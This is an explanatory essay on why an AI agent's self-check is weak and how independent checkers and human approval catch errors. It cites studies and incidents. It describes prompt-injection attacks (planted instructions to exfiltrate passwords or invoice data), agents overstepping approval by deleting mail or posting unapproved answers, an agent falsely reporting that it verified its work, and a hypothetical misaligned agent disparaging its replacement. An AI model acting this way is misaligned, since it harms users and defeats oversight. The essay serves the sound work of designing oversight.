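# Why an AI agent's own quality check is not enough, and how to check its proposals independently

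## Agents that propose, and the checks between a proposal and its user

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, files or program code. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar definition but puts more weight on autonomy, describing agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some independence to pursue specific goals. The risk comes from the actions an agent can take with its access, such as sending mail from a mailbox or deleting data from a company's servers.

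Many developers therefore have their agents make a proposal and wait for a person to respond. A proposal here is anything an agent puts before a user to accept or act on, such as a plan, a draft, a recommendation, a code change or a command. In suggest-only mode, the agent may make proposals, but a person must approve them before anything takes effect.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has two modes that require the user's approval. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it researches the task and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. The coding agent from the software firm LangChain can read files freely, but by default it must ask before changing or deleting them. Some tools also let the user revise a proposal. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang,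 2026) describes a review page where an agent submits emails, plans and code changes, and the user can edit a single paragraph or send one back for rewriting.

Suppose a catering firm has 200 supplier contracts, and its office manager asks an agent to read them all and propose which to cancel before they renew. The agent returns a table with each contract's notice period, the last date for giving notice, and a recommendation. It also drafts letters for the contracts it recommends cancelling, but sends nothing until she approves.

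Before she sees the table, the agent may do a self-check, meaning that it reviews its own proposal, usually in the same conversation and with its earlier reading and reasoning still in context. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with a built-in self-check. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan, which the user must accept, and then assigns the steps to other agents. At every round, the Orchestrator also judges progress on its own plan, recording in a "progress ledger" whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs revision.

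A checker is a separate model call, agent or program that judges a proposal it did not make. Magentic-UI also has one. Its developers label each type of action in advance as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). For the "maybe" group, a separately instructed language model decides whether a person has to approve the action, but not whether the action is a good idea. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode, now the usual starting mode, goes further and reviews actions in the user's place. A checker may even be the same model as the agent, called again in a new session without the conversation that produced the proposal, though that may not be separate enough.

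It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent's work is checked by the agent itself or by something independent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a team at Adobe runs an agent loop that builds and verifies pricing pages for more than 90 countries before engineers review the result. Those engineers would want to know whether "verifies" means that the agent rereads its own pages or that a different program compares them with the price list.

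An agent's proposal goes first to the agent's self-check, then to a separate checker if there is one, and then to the user before it takes effect.

### Harmful proposals and misleading ones

A harmful proposal would cause damage if somebody carried it out. A misleading proposal gives its reader a false belief, even if nobody carries it out. If the agent recommends that the catering firm drop its only supplier of refrigerated transport, and describes the consequences correctly, the proposal is harmful but not misleading. If it recommends keeping the laundry contract because the price is fixed, when the price rises every January, it misleads the office manager, even though keeping the contract may well be right.

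She approves a proposal only after reading it, so approval protects her much better in the transport case. She can refuse to drop the supplier, and no harm follows. She can also refuse the advice about the laundry, but she will still think the price is fixed and may put it in next year's budget.

An AI agent can contribute to serious harm just by giving a wrong answer, as an incident at Meta showed in March 2026. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted a wrong answer there without the engineer's approval, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, staff could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, though a spokesperson said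 that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent changed no settings and ran no commands; the employee caused the exposure by acting on its answer. A working approval rule would have kept the answer off the forum, but the same thing could have happened if the agent had shown it only to the engineer.

Experiments suggest that few people test every piece of advice before believing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists could see the images and were free to disagree with the suggestions. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from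 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. No real AI system produced the suggestions, and the researchers set the error rate, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital.

Bad advice also seems to reduce people's doubt. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost never declined to answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

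Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, that people can learn to discount a bad adviser if they are told the correct answers in time. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. A line in a table may sway its reader less, because the researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and arguing for an answer proved much more persuasive than just stating it. But the office manager is in the same position as the participants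 without feedback, since she finds out that a notice period was wrong only when a supplier rejects her letter.

There is some evidence that suggestions can influence even people who reject them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty, some with a deliberately biased writing aid. People who saw the aid's suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position it was biased toward, and even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. The study measured attitudes, though, and a view on the death penalty is probably easier to change than a belief about a date in a contract.

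### Where bad proposals come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An action that awaits approval is a proposal, and the list also applies fairly well to drafts and recommendations.

Anthropic's engineers treat overeagerness as the most pressing of four risks. An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. The second risk is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, e.g., it treats a database that a whole team uses as a private test copy. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions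 in a web page, file or message that the agent reads and may obey. For example, a line planted in a project file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical case, an agent comparing software suppliers might talk down the product that would replace it. The engineers had not seen misalignment in practice when they wrote the list in early 2026, and they tuned their checker to overeagerness and honest mistakes, of which they had real examples.

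They add that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That is right as far as blocking goes, but a checker first has to recognise the bad proposal, and what it needs for that depends on the cause. Overeagerness often shows when the checker compares the proposal with the user's request. An honest mistake may not, since a proposal can match the request perfectly and still rest on a wrong fact, so somebody has to check the fact itself. With prompt injection, a checker that reads the planted file is exposed to the same instructions that misled the agent. If the model is misaligned, its own account of why the proposal is sound is poor evidence.

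### Counting what a check gets wrong

A check can let a bad proposal through or reject a good one. The miss rate is the share of bad proposals that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good proposals that it rejects. Engineers, including Anthropic's, often call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose that 20 of the agent's 200 recommendations to the catering firm are bad, and that a checker goes through all of them:

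| | Checker rejects | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Good proposals | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The check misses 5 of the 20 bad proposals, a miss rate of 25%, and rejects 9 of the 180 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The office manager therefore sees 24 rejections, 9 of which are good proposals. More than a third of the rejections are false alarms, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because there are many more good proposals than bad ones.

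Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A checker that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero, but it would also reject every good proposal. In one test, Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands and let 116 through, a miss rate of 11%. That test can't give a false-alarm rate because it included no harmless commands. Rates based on small counts are also unreliable. With 20 bad proposals, one more miss would raise the catering firm's miss rate from 25% to 30%.

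### A wrong notice period

One of the firm's contracts is for packaging and costs £40,000 a year. It runs to 31 December and then renews for another year unless the firm gives at least 90 days' notice. The last day to give notice is 2 October.

The agent reads the contract in mid-September and records a notice period of 30 days. From this it correctly calculates a deadline of 1 December. It proposes to cancel and drafts a letter to go out on 16 November, so that the firm has time to find a cheaper supplier first. For its self-check, it rereads its own summary without reopening the contract, finds that the notice period, deadline and letter date are consistent, and reports that it has verified everything.

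This is an honest mistake, with no attacker or hidden goal behind it. If the office manager approves, the letter goes out more than six weeks late and the firm owes another £40,000, possibly on top of what it has promised a new supplier. Refusing may not help. She might well reply that she would rather decide in November. The agent would then do nothing, as the designers of suggest-only mode intended, and 2 October would still pass. The self-check report has also led her to believe, falsely, that the agent compared its table with the contracts.

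The agent and its self-check have both missed the error. The remaining checks are a separate checker, if the firm has one, and an office manager, who has 200 rows to read and a note that everything is in order. Which check in the chain could have caught the error, and why?

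## Judging whether suggest-only mode is protection enough

The office manager is the last check on the packaging contract, and in many set-ups the user is the only check apart from the agent itself. Suggest-only mode gives her some protection because no supplier gets a letter until she approves it, however wrong the agent's table is. She can also reject a recommendation without having to show that it is mistaken.

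Suggest-only mode works only if the software enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it started deleting mail anyway, apparently because her instruction had dropped out of its working memory while it was condensing a large inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue had put the rule in a prompt, which an agent can lose or disregard. In a true suggest-only mode, the software keeps the delete function locked until a person approves.

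Anyone who clicks "approve" unlocks it, though. The protection therefore depends on the person noticing that a proposal is bad.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic tested this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the ordinary one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no damage.

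Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the automated checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

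The testers would also have added little protection as a second check, because they refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker let through.

These figures probably don't carry over exactly to ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to explain why it was making the automated checker the default.

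People do better when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats, a poor result but far better than that of Anthropic's testers. However, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew their task was to spot them. Some players also did well only by refusing nearly everything. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

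*Habituation at the Gate*, published in 2026, also provides some evidence from real work. It covers 11,429 reviews in which 400 people repeatedly judged code changes from AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. The rise could partly reflect well-earned trust, since an approval rate doesn't show how many faulty changes got through. But approving more while commenting less is at least consistent with reviewers no longer looking closely.

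### Which proposals people read

In everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 5 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of all commands. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they are willing to say no to some kinds of proposal.

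Users can probably judge a plan more easily than a command. A plan may come only once in a task, in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. But a user may be asked to approve eighty commands in a day, and the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

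According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Anthropic's figures are therefore weak evidence that users have confidence in the agent.

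The 39% rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch errors in them. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their mind, and neither requires checking a fact. People may also pay less attention once they have approved a plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully are as careful with the actions it proposes.

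The catering firm's table is a bit of both. It arrives once and in plain language, like a plan, but the office manager has to make 200 separate decisions to review it. She would probably notice a recommendation she disliked, such as dropping a supplier she has known for years, but she is much less likely to notice a wrong number in row 140.

### Finished work that looks right

Even people who do check can miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to do with a coding agent's help. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two it made an error that caused an automatic test to fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two the code contained a silent defect, an error the test didn't catch. The instructions warned everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

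Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but much of it couldn't have exposed the error. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example that came with the task, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants' targeted checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in 5 of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

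The office manager could easily make the same mistake. If she rereads the row for the packaging contract, or counts back 30 days from 31 December, she will find no discrepancy. She would have to open the contract to find the error, and nothing in the table gives her a reason to choose that contract over the other 199.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, whereas experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The share fixed also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall result isn't a general miss rate for human reviewers. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as a hint, since the second figure comes from just six people.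 If the effect is real, it is worrying, because a good agent is right most of the time and most of its errors will follow a run of successes.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

If reviewers miss errors because an agent's record of its work is long and tedious, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

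The first study looked at the existing display, which lists the agent's steps alongside summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

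In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry out one of them badly, and a flowchart tends to hide that.

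For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. They found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds on average compared with 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

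Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. In effect, participants saw a neat presentation of the agent's opinion of its own work. The note on the catering firm's table that the agent has verified everything is a cruder version of the same thing.

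### Experts and the explanations they receive

Expert reviewers have the same problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the previous section, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

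Training may not be enough to prevent this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

An AI system can also mislead an expert by leaving something out. In another study in the review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained more AI errors than a clinic would see. But it points to a gap in suggest-only mode, since a person can't reject what the agent doesn't propose. If the agent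 leaves a contract out of its table, the contract renews because the office manager has no row to question.

Asking the agent to explain itself seems an obvious remedy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested it in a randomised experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

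The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. The researchers suspect that doctors stop thinking of other possibilities because a list of five looks complete.

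This result supports step-by-step explanations less strongly than it first appears to. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% if they saw little more than the answer, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Some of the benefit may have come from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step, since it was right in 80% of those cases and in 75% when it just answered. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. That comparison also removes many of the cases in which the form could have mattered most.

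A reviewer can also reach the same wrong answer as an AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had an AI system produce diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the system was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time, and doctors who had not seen it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The study had only 13 doctors, so the difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% figure suggests that human reviewers and AI systems often find the same cases hard.

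### Approved steps and an outcome nobody approved

Proposals that are each acceptable on their own can also cause damage in combination. Suppose the agent recommends cancelling the catering firm's backup refrigerated carrier, because the main carrier has enough vans. Sixty rows later it recommends cancelling the main carrier, because the backup is cheaper. Each recommendation makes sense while the other contract is still running. If the office manager approves both, the firm has no refrigerated transport, even though the agent never proposed that.

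*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user allows the agent to send only the totals to the firm's outside auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the user sees nothing wrong with the request. To recognise the problem, the user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier and connect it with the original restriction.

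The researchers then tested how much the approval screen matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Some violations were visible in the request itself, and others depended on earlier steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
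| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. On violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the statement made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

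So approval can fail for lack of information as well as lack of attention. A reviewer who reads every word of a short prompt still can't see a consequence the prompt leaves out. In a test where half of all requests were unsafe, people using the best of the four screens still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare.

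### When a person's approval is enough

Suggest-only mode can be enough protection when an agent makes few proposals, each one is easy to verify, and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to check them properly.

Medical evidence suggests that it matters a great deal how easily people can check an AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. The review suggests that this is because a radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested that explanation, but it would also account for the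 wrong notice period. A reviewer can easily check the number against the contract, but with only the table can do little more than guess whether it is plausible.

In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the silent defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). A firm that expects its reviewer to approve a proposal every few seconds shouldn't count on that reviewer to catch many errors.

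Expertise is hard to maintain without practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. There is an early sign of the problem in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors at four Polish clinics found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the three months before with the three months after, so something else that changed in that time may explain the drop.

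An organisation can make its reviewers' job more manageable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, grouping related actions for review, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This is especially useful for deciding whether approval is enough, because it shows the organisation how often its own reviewers miss errors in its own work. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which measured how easily 303 people fell for deception delivered through an agent, adds that warnings should interrupt the user and that checking should take little effort.

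Some decisions already meet these conditions. Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and such changes are probably rare enough for someone to read each one carefully. A caterer with ten contracts could also rely on suggest-only mode, provided that the office manager opened every contract and checked the notice period. At five minutes each, ten contracts would take her less than an hour, but 200 would take almost 17 hours, and she asked the agent to read them because she didn't have that time. She might reasonably check the ten most expensive ones herself, but she would be relying on the agent's self-check for the other 190.

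## Finding out what the agent's own check misses

The self-check that the office manager relies on takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation, and the developer only has to add an instruction. It can also remove errors that would otherwise waste her time.

### Errors that a second look removes

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer questions and then revise their answers without tools or outside feedback. The models gained most on a kind of logic puzzle in which they had to set variables to true or false so that every condition held. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can go through the conditions one at a time. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these puzzles.

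A second look helped less on questions without such an easy test. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer in 12.75% of cases and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 13.25%, so the second look slightly lowered its accuracy.

The catering firm's self-check can catch easy errors, such as a letter dated after its own deadline or a table with 199 rows instead of 200, but not the wrong notice period.

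Researchers used to be more pessimistic about self-checks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that those models were from 2023 and that newer ones may behave differently. Developers have also begun to train models to check their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to find and fix faults in its own mathematical proofs before submitting them.

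The broad conclusion of 2024 has therefore been replaced by a narrower one, that a self-check's value depends on the task and the model's training. A proof is well suited to self-checking because, like the logic puzzle, it contains most of what a reader needs to check it, whereas checking a summary of a contract also requires the contract.

### One misreading behind the proposal and the check

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives a short formal account of how a proposal and its check can agree and both be wrong. Let *S* be the specification, the written statement of what a program must do, and let *Ŝ* be the agent's interpretation of it. The agent writes both a program *P* and a set of tests *T* from *Ŝ*, and keeps working until *P* passes *T*. If *Ŝ* differs from *S*, then *P* and *T* can agree with each other while both disagree with *S*. A pass is evidence that *P*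 matches *Ŝ*, but the developer wanted to know whether *P* matches *S*.

For the packaging contract, *S* is the clause that requires 90 days' notice, and *Ŝ* is the agent's belief that it requires 30. The row in the table, the draft letter and the check that their dates are consistent all follow from *Ŝ*, so the check would pass however many times the agent repeated it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters in programming. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard exercises, excluding those with faults so obvious that they failed more than half of the reference tests. Then they asked the same models to write tests. The tests exposed about 14% of the faults when the request came in the same conversation, after the faulty program, and 25% when the model worked in a new conversation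 from the task description alone.

Seeing the faulty program also made the models worse at finding faults, even in a new conversation. When the researchers showed them both the task description and the program, the models found a smaller share of the faults than with the description alone, by about 13 percentage points on average. With the program visible, the description hardly helped, which suggests that the models were inferring from the program what it should do. Asking them to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, didn't make up for the loss.

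*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. When models wrote tests from faulty code, only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Models that reason at length before answering tended to write more tests that accepted the faulty behavior as correct.

Neither result gives a miss rate for an agent that reads contracts. The exercises by Konstantinou and colleagues were short, the models were mostly small, and the selection favoured faults that are hard to find. Even the tests from the new conversation missed three-quarters of them. But the comparison is fair, because the same models faced the same faults. All five did worse when they were shown the faulty work.

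### Checking only what the agent thought of

An agent can understand its task perfectly and still check too little of it. In Sion and April's notation, *Ŝ* may equal *S* while *T* covers only the cases the agent thought of. The agent chooses the tests itself, so they omit any case it overlooked. In Sion and April's own trial, the agent's programs were correct but its tests missed subtle interactions between functions, so a later change could have broken those functions without any test failing.

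Suppose the catering firm's cleaning contract requires 60 days' notice, sent by registered post to the supplier's head office. The agent gets the notice period and deadline right, then drafts an email. Its self-check confirms the period, the deadline and the date on the notice, but not the method of delivery, because the agent never treated that as part of the task. The supplier may be entitled to ignore the email.

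More checking of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its own work and 4,374 when it worked from the task description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Both sets ran about 97% of the lines in the programs, so a developer judging only by the number of tests and the share of code they covered would have preferred the worse set. This happened partly because the model had seen the faulty code, but the result still shows that a long list of completed checks can be poor evidence that the work is correct.

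The office manager could improve matters by writing the list herself. If she tells the agent to record the notice period, the method of delivery and the address for every contract, it at least has to look for all three. She can only list points she thinks of, but she will probably think of some that the agent would miss.

### Leniency toward the model's own turn

In a conversation with a language model, the user and the model take turns writing. When the model checks its own work, that work is usually in one of its own turns. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this placement affects the model's verdict.

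The researchers had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate work in three settings. In the new-context setting, the work appeared in a user message with no earlier conversation. In the previous-turn setting, it appeared as the model's own last message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn setting, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated each patch for correctness. The researchers ran the projects' own tests to find out which patches worked. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

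| How the model saw its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new context | 0.99 |
| As its previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn | 0.89 |

The model therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly when it rated the patch in a new context, and about 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same turn. Rating in the same turn raised the scores of faulty patches more than those of working ones, which undermines a check meant to make faulty patches stand out.

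In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues tested prompt injection by planting code comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and asked for something insecure. They kept only the cases in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve the patch when it appeared as its own work than when the model saw it in a new context.

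In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it judged the leak in a new context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. Stating who wrote the work also had little effect. In a new context, the models' average ratings of an insecure patch usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the request attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to no one. The bias seems to depend on where the work appears in the conversation.

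It also depends on whether the model wrote the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patches appeared in Claude's own turn. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of errors the model didn't make could therefore get an excellent score for a check that is much weaker in use.

The effect appeared in every model, but not in every combination of model and task. The conversations were also short and simple, so it isn't clear how strong the bias would be after hours of work, when an agent's software may have condensed the early part of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias, but a developer can still avoid it by moving the work into a new context before asking for a verdict.

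### Being able to correct an error and doing it

A model that misses an error in its own work may be unable to recognise it, or it may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model could then continue. If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the miss.

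Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning, on trivial questions, school mathematics and harder problems. The "blind spot" is the share of a model's success with the user's errors that disappears when the same errors are its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate on its own errors ÷ success rate on the user's errors)

The average was 64.5%. Roughly, for every 100 problems that a model got right after the user made an error, it got 35 right when the same error appeared in its own answer.

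Tsui then appended the single word "Wait" to the model's faulty answer and let it continue. That cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word gives no information about what is wrong, or even that anything is, so the models must already have had the ability to find these errors but didn't use it until something prompted them to.

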